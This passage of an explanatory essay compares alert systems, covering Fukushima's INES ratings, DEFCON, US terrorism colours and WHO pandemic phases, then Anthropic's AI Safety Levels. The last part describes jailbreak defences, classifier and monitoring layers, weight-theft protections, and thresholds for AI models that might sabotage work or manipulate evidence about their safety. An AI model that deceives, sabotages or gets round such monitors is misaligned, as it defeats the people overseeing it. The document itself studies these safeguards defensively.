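The government ordered the first evacuation less than five hours after TEPCO's judgement, on the basis that emergency cooling had stopped at two reactors. This decision did not require an estimate of how much radiation would escape. By the evening of 12 March, the order covered everyone within 20 km. The Level 7 rating came 32 days after the accident began, after most of the release had happened.

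If Japan had used INES to trigger evacuation, Level 5 would have been a natural choice, because its description mentions a release that is likely to call for protective action. The evacuation would then have started on 18 March, about six days after the actual 20 km order. More than 50,000 people within 10 km of the plant could have been at home when a hydrogen explosion wrecked the Unit 1 building on the afternoon of 12 March, and during the releases of the following days.

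A lower threshold would not have solved the problem. Under a Level 4 rule, the order might have come by 13 March, still after the explosion. Level 3 includes events in which nothing escapes and the plant is soon safe again, so a Level 3 rule would lead to many pointless evacuations. It would also not help officials choose between a 3 km and a 20 km evacuation zone, since the scale does not include wind or population.

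Better measurements might have led to a high rating sooner, since a melted core counts under the barriers criterion even if nothing has escaped. But the accident had disabled many of the instruments staff needed. According to *Events following Japan's worst quake and nuclear incident*, TEPCO confirmed the meltdowns only two months later. An emergency action level avoids this problem because the loss of cooling, or even the loss of the instruments, can trigger it.

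The actual response was also delayed. The government declared an emergency almost two and a half hours after TEPCO's judgement, and it widened the evacuation zone twice over the next day. The 10 km order came about ten hours before the explosion, which is roughly the time the IAEA's experts now allow for the first steps of an evacuation. The 20 km order came almost three hours after the explosion.

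### Why the industry keeps both, and how people confuse them

A severity rating should become more accurate as investigators learn more, even if that takes a month, but an emergency class has to be good enough to act on within minutes. Suppose an operator declares a General Emergency because the core is about to overheat, and the crew then restores cooling just in time. Both the declaration and an INES rating of 3 or below would be correct. Raising the rating to match the declaration would mislead the public about the harm, and operators would be discouraged from declaring early if the class were lowered to match the rating. A severity scale for AI incidents would likewise need a separate set of alert states.

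The two systems are easy to confuse. On 15 March 2011, the head of France's nuclear regulator put the Fukushima accident at Level 6, while Japan still rated it Level 4. The Christian Science Monitor's *Another earthquake shakes Japan, Fukushima evacuated* reported that the "international alert" had been upgraded from a level 4 "disaster" to a level 6 "incident". There was no such alert, only the French official's opinion on severity, which changed nobody's duties in Japan. The article also mislabeled Level 6, which is a serious accident on the INES scale.

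Official wording can add to the confusion. The US classes have names, but Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2024) also numbers them, starting with 1 for an Unusual Event. That makes a General Emergency a 4, the same number that INES gives to an accident with local consequences. The word "alert" is also misleading, since an Alert is only the second-lowest US class. *Nuclear Emergency Classification Levels*, from Louisiana's emergency office, GOHSEP, says residents need to do nothing when a plant declares an Alert.

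## DEFCON and public warning systems: levels that change readiness

DEFCON, short for "defense readiness condition", is a five-level alert scale for the US armed forces. DEFCON 5 is normal peacetime readiness and DEFCON 1 is readiness for imminent war. A single DEFCON order can cover every American base, ship and missile crew worldwide, whereas a nuclear plant's emergency class covers one site. Governments and international bodies have also created alert scales for the general public. Two of these, the US colour-coded terrorism alerts and WHO's pandemic phases, caused so much confusion that officials replaced them.

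### What changes at each level

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed services, created the DEFCON system in 1959. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*, the United States and Canada agreed on five common conditions after communication mix-ups during an air-defence exercise called Top Hand. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) recounts that the founding memo called for "a uniform system of progressive readiness" so that commanders would get clear and timely orders. The general descriptions below are close to those in the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*. Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

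| Level | Name in exercises | General description | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal peacetime readiness | The default |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | More intelligence gathering and tighter security | SAC for much of the Cold War |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Readiness above normal | US forces worldwide, October 1973 |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum | SAC, October 1962 |
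| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness for war | None known |

The exercise names keep anyone from mistaking a drill for a real order. If missiles are already in the air, two further "emergency conditions" apply, and other forces then go to DEFCON 1 automatically.

These descriptions are vague because each command has its own plan for each level. When ordered to go to DEFCON 3, commanders are supposed to carry out their DEFCON 3 plans. Most of those plans remain secret, and even the declassified procedures of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) lack the details of the alert system. Most of what the public knows about the practical changes comes from military histories and people who were on duty during an alert.

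### Different commands at different levels

Under the 1979 procedures, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then, through the Joint Chiefs, to the commanders. The White House and the Joint Chiefs can change the level for one service or one region, and commanders can raise it for their own units. In the notation used earlier, each command i has its own alert state Aᵢ(t). People who say "the United States went to DEFCON 2" in 1962 are applying the most urgent of these states, min Aᵢ(t), to every command.

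Smithsonian magazine counts at least a dozen limited alerts since 1959 and four worldwide ones. The first worldwide alert came in May 1960, when a summit in Paris collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. The others were during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. None of the worldwide orders raised readiness above DEFCON 3.

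A limited alert can still involve large forces. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a poplar tree in the Korean Demilitarized Zone. US forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3. Hundreds of trucks moved artillery and ammunition towards the border, and B-52 bombers flew in from Guam while soldiers went back to cut down the tree. The Air Force historian Jerome Martin said the alert did what people normally expect of a DEFCON change, making the forces readier to fight and signalling to North Korea that they might.

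Each level triggers a fixed set of actions, so officials sometimes have to order the whole set to get one part of it. On 11 September 2001, they knew that DEFCON 3 was poorly suited to hijacked airliners, according to Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear alerts. They ordered it anyway because it was the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. The order also put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, which did nothing against hijackers.

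The United States does not publish its current DEFCON level, and any level shown on a website is a guess based on the news. DEFCON can still pass the test of visibility, because the people who must act on a change are told directly. They also have to know what the level means. In January 1991 the captain of the battleship *Wisconsin* announced that the ship was at DEFCON 2, and one officer turned to a spy novel to find out what that meant.

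### October 1962: raising the level and keeping it up

In mid-October 1962, American analysts found Soviet nuclear missile sites in photographs of Cuba. On 22 October, the day President Kennedy announced the discovery, the Air Force chief, Curtis LeMay, sent a memo of proposals to Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. According to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, LeMay wanted DEFCON 3 for US forces worldwide, bombers dispersed to more airfields, some nuclear-armed bombers always in the air, and a "maximum readiness posture" for Strategic Air Command (SAC). Taylor approved the list but delayed the last item until the naval blockade of Cuba took effect. SAC then adopted the posture by moving to DEFCON 2, the only time it reached that level during the Cold War.

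By 24 October, SAC had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready to strike Soviet targets, with 65 armed bombers in the air at any moment, according to an internal history described by William Burr of the National Security Archive (*Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*). LeMay had proposed the measures to deter Soviet military action, so Soviet leaders were meant to notice them. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) reports that from the Berlin crisis of 1948 onwards, American leaders put forces on alert "almost routinely" to deter opponents or support diplomacy.

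The crisis cost the Defense Department at least $165 million, or about $1.43 billion in 2013 dollars. It also disrupted training. In November, planners wanted large exercises to prepare for a possible invasion of Cuba, but Air Force units could not take part unless they relaxed their alert. The planners decided to stay on alert and skip the exercises. A long period at high readiness can therefore make a force less capable, because it leaves less opportunity to train.

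Military operations during a crisis can also create new dangers. On 27 October, US ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Nobody in Washington knew that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain thought he was under attack and came very close to firing the torpedo.

Lowering the alert level took much longer than raising it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles, but by Burr's account SAC stayed on high alert for almost four more weeks, until 24 November. Other accounts date the end of DEFCON 2 to 15 November. The Americans had reasons to wait, since on 3 November the Defense Intelligence Agency still had no conclusive evidence that the missiles were leaving, and the two governments were still arguing about Soviet bombers in Cuba.

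One part of the military preparations did have a date attached. The Navy was holding passenger ships in port in New York for the invasion force, at $10,000 a day per ship. In early November a general on the Joint Staff suggested keeping them until 10 November, with reviews on 8 November and every ten days after that.

### October 1973: an alert meant as a message

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By late October Israel was winning and had trapped an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. US intelligence reported that the Soviet Union had put seven airborne divisions on alert, apparently to go to Egypt's aid. On the night of 24 October, Henry Kissinger, then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, met with a small group of senior officials, and they ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide.

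Accounts differ on whether President Nixon took part. Nixon Foundation (2014) credits him with raising the alert and quotes his recollection in his memoirs that "we needed action, even the shock of a military alert". Burr (2009) attributes the order to Kissinger and the Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger, and notes that Nixon was apparently indisposed that night and may have had no role.

Blair was on duty underground at a missile base in Montana when the order came. Blair and a fellow officer checked that the blast doors were closed, opened their safes, and laid their launch keys and authentication cards on the console, where they stayed until the alert ended. Blair later explained that this saved a little time, since an officer might forget the safe's combination. On Guam, Steve Winkle's crew got two more B-52s ready, handed them to other crews, and stayed on standby with a third.

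At a base in New Hampshire, security rules made the alert harder to sustain. The FB-111A bomber had a crew of two. Until their aircraft was formally on alert, neither man could be alone with the secret war orders, so neither could sleep or even go to the toilet without the other. One pilot, Ed MacNeil, recalled sleeping less than two hours in 36. The weather was bad, and the bomber was heavier than he had ever flown it.

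A change in the declared level matters most where people are not yet ready. DEFCON 3 changed little for the US fleet in the Mediterranean, because its ships were already shadowing Soviet warships at close range and its posture was well above normal.

Kissinger wanted to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt, and none went, but this does not prove that the alert kept them out or that the Soviets had meant to send them. In an article on the history website Bunk, one military historian calls the decision "very questionable", and James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the episode probably the most dangerous moment of the second half of the Cold War.

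Kissinger had expected the alert to stay out of the news, but word spread from military units to reporters almost at once, and critics accused Nixon of using the alert to distract from the Watergate scandal. On 26 October, *The New York Times* printed an explanation of all five conditions. The worldwide alert ended the same day, but the Mediterranean fleet stayed at DEFCON 3 until mid-November, after the two navies had moved apart. In 2009 the Air Force still refused to confirm that the alert had happened, citing national security.

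### Terrorism alerts that stayed on yellow

The US Homeland Security Advisory System rated the risk of terrorist attack by colour: green for low, then blue, yellow, orange, and red for severe. The government created it in 2002 under the Justice Department, as Security Magazine's *DHS to Review Homeland Security Advisory System* notes, and later moved it to the new Department of Homeland Security. The national level started at yellow, "elevated", and never dropped below that in nine years. The level for airlines went to orange or above in August 2006. An archived copy of the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page from November 2010 shows the country still at yellow and airlines still at orange.

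People could not tell from a yellow alert which city or industry was at risk, when an attack might come, or what to do differently that day. The colours were more useful to institutions. Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* points out that a change of colour was a handy way to set off procedures in national and local police forces. The general public had no such procedures to follow. Some people also suspected the government of changing the level for political reasons, which was hard to disprove when it gave so little evidence.

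In 2009, a task force led by the former FBI and CIA director William Webster and the former White House adviser Fran Townsend reviewed the system and found public indifference at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence". *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) gives the task force's main proposals, which were to cut the five levels to three and make their meaning clearer to the public. The task force also wanted to lower the normal level to blue. According to findings quoted in Security Debrief, no staff worked full time on running the system in a crisis. Seven years after the system began, the task force still had to ask for basics such as criteria for issuing an alert and a procedure for applying them to new information.

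In April 2011 the department replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no permanent level. Officials issue an "elevated" alert for a credible threat and an "imminent" alert for one that is also specific and about to happen. Where they can, they describe the threat, the places or industries at risk, and what people should do. Every alert has an expiry date, which officials can extend if new information justifies it.

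This removed the permanent yellow, but the department then issued no alerts for more than four years, not even after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. In December 2015 it added a third product, the bulletin, for general trends that do not amount to a specific threat. The first bulletin lasted six months, and the department issued another as it was about to expire, a practice that would make expiry dates less useful if it became routine.

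### Pandemic phases that people read as severity

WHO had a six-phase scale for pandemic influenza when a new H1N1 virus, "swine flu", appeared in the spring of 2009. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions, and Phase 6, a pandemic, required them in a second region as well. WHO declared Phase 5 on 29 April and Phase 6 on 11 June.

The virus met the definition of Phase 6, but most people who caught it recovered without treatment. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, described the pandemic as moderate on the day of the declaration, but many people took the top of a six-point scale to mean the worst kind of disease. Some governments had tied parts of their national plans to the phases, including vaccine contracts, so the move to Phase 6 also committed them to spending money. When the disease turned out milder than feared, critics accused WHO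 of exaggerating, and some suspected that drug companies had influenced the organization.

A page on WHO's website added to the confusion by describing an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which was never part of the formal phase definitions. WHO removed the wording in May 2009 without explaining why, and it looked to some as if the organisation had loosened the definition in order to declare a pandemic.

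An independent committee under Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the response and reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for lacking a consistent, understandable measure of severity and called the phases needlessly complex. It suggested that three might be enough: a baseline, an alert phase and a pandemic.

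In 2013 WHO adopted four phases instead: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. It separated the global phases from national action so that each country could act on its own risk assessment, and it began developing separate measures of severity. The drawback is that health ministries can no longer tell from the global phase what they should do. WHO's member states have since added a different kind of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the director-general can declare under amended health regulations that took effect in September 2025. The definition covers spread, pressure on health systems, and social and economic disruption, so wide spread alone should not qualify.

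### When raising the level is worth it

A higher posture has a cost whether or not the threat is real. Let C be that cost, p the probability that the threat is real, and L the loss that the higher posture would avert if it is. Staying put then has an expected cost of pL, and raising the level costs C. Raising is the better choice when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L.

If an attack would cause a loss fifty times the cost of preparing for it, officials are right to raise the alert level whenever the chance of a real threat is above 2%. Waiting until an attack is more likely than not would be waiting far too long.

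The following example is invented. Suppose that a serious threat is present in 0.2% of weeks. A warning signal catches 90% of threats, but it also goes off in 5% of the weeks with no threat. C/L is 2%, as above. In 10,000 weeks there are 20 threats, and the signal catches 18 of them. It also gives 499 false alarms in the other 9,980 weeks. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

p = 18 / (18 + 499) ≈ 3.5%.

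That is above 2%, so officials should raise the level every time the signal goes off, even though about 96 in 100 alarms will be false. The table compares three policies over the 10,000 weeks, counting each week at the higher level as a loss of 1 and each threat that officials haven't prepared for as a loss of 50.

| Policy | Cost of higher posture | Losses from threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
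| Never raise the level | 0 | 20 × 50 = 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Raise it for a week after each alarm | 517 | 2 × 50 = 100 | 617 |
| Keep it raised all the time | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Responding to alarms is better than ignoring them, even though so many are false. Staying at the higher level permanently averts every loss, but it is by far the worst policy.

False alarms can still ruin a good system if people stop responding. The example has almost three alarms a year but a real one only about every eleven years, so someone could work there for a decade without seeing a real threat. If staff become careless and their response averts only half the loss, L falls from 50 to 25 and C/L rises to 4%, so an alarm with a 3.5% chance of being real is no longer worth acting on. Officials can reduce this risk by saying in advance how many false alarms to expect, so people don't take each one as a sign that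 the system is broken.

The rule also assumes that raising the level does not change the chance of the threat. This is reasonable for a hurricane but not for an opponent who is watching. Let p₀ and L₀ be the probability of an attack and the loss from it if the level stays put, and p₁ and L₁ the same two quantities if it rises. Raising the level then makes sense when

p₀L₀ − p₁L₁ > C.

In 1973 Kissinger was betting that p₁ was lower than p₀. If the Soviet leaders had read the alert as preparation for an attack, p₁ could have been higher, and the alert could have been a mistake even if it had cost nothing. Nobody can measure either probability in such a crisis, so the inequality is mainly useful for showing what the decision-makers disagree about.

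### Rules for coming down

The same reasoning applies to lowering the level. In the invented example, a week without an alarm has about a 0.02% chance of containing a threat, roughly a hundredth of the 2% needed to justify the higher posture, so the level should come down once an alarm has passed.

Officials often find it hard to lower an alert level because everyone will know whom to blame if an attack follows. Keeping the level up inconveniences many people slightly, through longer airport queues or cancelled leave, and no one in particular has to answer for it. An official concerned only with their own career may well keep the alert at yellow for years. A rule written in advance makes it easier to lower the level, because the official can cite it to justify the decision.

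A level that never falls also stops carrying information. If the level is yellow every week, then

P(threat | yellow) = P(threat),

and someone who looks at the colour learns nothing they did not already know. In the example that probability is 0.2%, a tenth of what would justify doing anything. People who ignored the yellow alerts were arguably responding sensibly.

Lowering the level too readily also causes problems. If a command has to disperse its bombers each time the level rises and bring them home each time it falls, crews will fly back and forth when a threat hovers around the threshold. One remedy is to use two thresholds, for example raising the level when p passes 2% and lowering it only when p drops below 1%. The level then changes less often but stays high for some extra weeks.

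Expiry dates and review dates both force a decision about whether to continue an alert, but if nobody acts, only an expiry date ends it. Expiry dates suit terrorism warnings to the public, because a stale alert steadily damages trust. For SAC in November 1962, a fixed review date was safer. An expiry date would have been reckless, because a missed meeting could have sent the bombers home while Soviet missiles were still in Cuba.

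Either way, someone has to look for evidence that the danger has passed, even though the alarm itself often arrives with little effort from the people who receive it. In 1962 that meant sending more reconnaissance flights over Cuba and working out how many ships it would take to carry the missiles back to the Soviet Union.

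## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of safeguards that Anthropic applies to its Claude models. Anthropic introduced them in September 2023 in its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. An ASL applies to a single model, unlike a DEFCON order, which covers every unit of a command at once. Anthropic has released two models on the same day at different levels. The meaning of the term has changed several times.

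### From classes of model to sets of safeguards

The first version loosely followed the US biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities. Anthropic put Claude at this level at the time because any instructions it gave for a bioweapon were too unreliable, or too easy to find with a search engine, to be much use. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. The same number described both the model and the safeguards it needed, whereas biosafety uses risk groups for pathogens and biosafety levels for safeguards.

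Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing version 3.0 of the policy that this was because it was hard to specify the right safeguards for models still several generations away.

In version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic limited the term "ASL" to safeguards and introduced separate capability thresholds for models. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this let the company match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model. ASLs became containment tiers, and Anthropic now used the thresholds to classify hazards. It also changed one of its original triggers for ASL-3 safeguards, a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a "checkpoint"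 that leads to more testing.

Version 2.1, in March 2025, went further. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped the promise because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model's hazard is better written as a list than as a number,

h(x) = (h₁(x), h₂(x), …, hₖ(x)),

with one entry for each dangerous ability. If one model is better at biology and another is better at AI research, neither is simply "higher", and a single level for each would hide the difference.

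Since version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic has used ASLs only for the safeguards it maintains on existing models. It no longer lists controls in advance for more capable models because it came to see that approach as too rigid. Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. WHO made a similar change in 2020, when it replaced numbered laboratory levels with risk assessment. Both approaches are harder to check than a list of controls, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

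| Version | What an ASL number referred to | How Anthropic planned for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A class of models and its safeguards | A promise to define the next level in time |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A set of safeguards | Capability thresholds with required safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A set of safeguards | The same, without the promise to define the next level |
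| 3.0, February 2026, and later | The safeguards on existing models | Arguments that the remaining risk is low |

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on the policy's web page, last updated on 2 December.

### The ASL-3 activation of May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for every earlier model. It did rule out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4, and for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model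 released the same day under ASL-2.

This reasoning follows from a change in October 2024, when Anthropic began requiring an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. A model without such a case got the stricter safeguards by default. Let q be the probability, given all the tests, that a model has crossed the threshold. A company that waits for proof upgrades its safeguards only when q is close to 1. A company that follows the "cannot rule out" rule upgrades them unless q is below some small number ε. The earlier comparison of costs and losses suggests setting ε near C/L. If the safeguards cost a fiftieth of the harm they would avert, ε is 2%, so even a model with a 10% chance of having crossed the threshold needs them.

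The new deployment safeguards mainly targeted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic (2026) keeps its October 2024 plan for them on its policy updates page. The plan had four layers:

1. Access controls fit the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted safety tester, for example, can work with fewer restrictions.
2. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, read prompts and answers in real time. They update their score as each piece of the answer appears and can stop it partway through.
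3. Slower monitoring looks at completed exchanges. A cheap model scans everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
4. Staff look for jailbreaks that got through and quickly retrain the classifiers against them.

The classifiers Anthropic switched on in May 2025 covered a narrow range of weapons-related topics, so most users would rarely encounter them. The company also paid outside researchers to find jailbreaks.

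Anthropic's security measures protected the model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets in training. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model with no classifiers at all. Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. This works because the files are very large. With invented numbers, a terabyte of weights leaving at one megabyte per second would take

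10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds,

or about eleven and a half days, which gives staff time to notice.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-3 no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or any employee working for a hostile state. The company argued that a weapons catastrophe was more likely to come from a jailbreak that many people could use than from a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. This is a reasonable argument about biological weapons. Still, relaxing a standard just before having to meet it looks bad, and the episode shows that the requirements for ASL-3 can weaken from one month to the next.

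Anthropic called the activation precautionary and provisional. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding. It has since kept the protections and now plans to maintain measures that are "equally or more robust" over time.

The "cannot rule out" rule allows a fast step up but makes stepping down unlikely. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily. Once a model passes every easy test, only failing a harder one could bring q back below ε. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

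Similar doubts then arose about AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level research work, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. OpenAI reached a similar "cannot rule out" finding about its Astra model in August 2026.

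### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to stop

Until 2026, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 removed this commitment.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Unclear test results made it hard to persuade anyone else that a threshold mattered. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And the safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, a US research organisation, that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

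These reasons stem from a collective action problem, in which each party would do better if all held back but loses by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

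The argument depends on how rivals would respond. Suppose three careless developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and one careful developer has a 1% chance. These figures are invented, and the risks are assumed to be independent. As in the earlier example of laboratory escapes, let P be the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe, which here is about 6.8%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, P falls to about 5.9%. The pause raises P only if the other developers' risk rises above about 2.3% each, for instance because they no longer have a careful competitor to match.

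Anthropic has some evidence that rivals follow its example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version, and some companies have added classifiers for biological weapons. But nobody has observed what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped. A pause by a leading company might also be the clearest warning governments could get. A company that earns money from continuing has a motive to find the argument for continuing convincing, which is a good reason for outsiders to check it.

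The old commitment was never absolute. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post giving a personal view from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. People could easily think the company had made a stricter commitment.

In an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they think it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice. They value the transparency of the new reports but note that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In their view, whether the update does more good than harm will depend on how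 Anthropic carries it out and how other developers react.

In a February 2026 interview with TIME magazine, Chris Painter of the research group METR raised a different concern. He worried that without thresholds to halt development, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic's risk ratings give this concern some support. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a technology blog, the company raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. The policy does not require any particular action after such a change, so the rating could rise several more times without forcing a decision. However, Anthropic still has thresholds, and some of its plans depend on them.

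### The thresholds and reports of 2026

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic separately lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

| Threshold | What counts | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
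| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Extend protections at least that strong to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that sabotage could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk |
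| Automated research and development (R&D) | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests |

The industry list is much more demanding. At the automated R&D threshold, for example, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even its own chief executive could not misuse the model to cause a catastrophe.

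Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. It assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, whether models have crossed any thresholds, and whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the decision.

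A report can be out of date when it is published, because its coverage can stop as much as 30 days before publication. A model that Anthropic starts using internally the day after coverage stops could then go unreported for about seven months, because the first report would come out 30 days later without covering it and the second would follow six months after that. Off-cycle analyses shorten this delay for the most important models. If Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a risk analysis at the same time. For an internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated R&D, it has 30 days to publish one. However, the 30 days start when the company determines that the risks are greater, and there is no deadline for making that determination. Staff inside the company can act much sooner, so the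 delay mostly affects governments, rivals and researchers, who may have to wait for publication before they can respond.

Outside review is required only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the automated R&D threshold, and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thought it should next time.

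METR has reviewed parts of the reports anyway and has reached different conclusions from Anthropic's. In its first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating R&D was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may catch errors, but it cannot count as independent, and Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may eventually be able to manipulate evidence about their safety.

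Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve highly capable models:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

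Third, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is markedly better than its own and that it could adopt at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay anything to do so.

These promises do not cover what may be the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not commit to it. The second promise is also hard to trigger, because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The first promise has an unusual rule for de-escalation, because Anthropic's obligation to delay can end when a rival catches up, even though the danger may then be greater than before. SAC, by contrast, stayed on high alert in 1962 until the missiles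 were leaving Cuba.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants governments to fill this gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but argues that developers must slow down. He proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. In the meantime, Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees' access.

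### A threshold met by expectation

The automated R&D threshold is the closest thing to an alert state in Anthropic's policy, because it can be met by the company's overall pace of progress and not only by the abilities of one model. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate, automation could plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

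Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' improvement in one. If AI systems would normally improve by a factor of r in a year, they would instead improve by r². In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so r is 9 and the doubled rate gives a factor of 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since twice the input need not produce twice the output.

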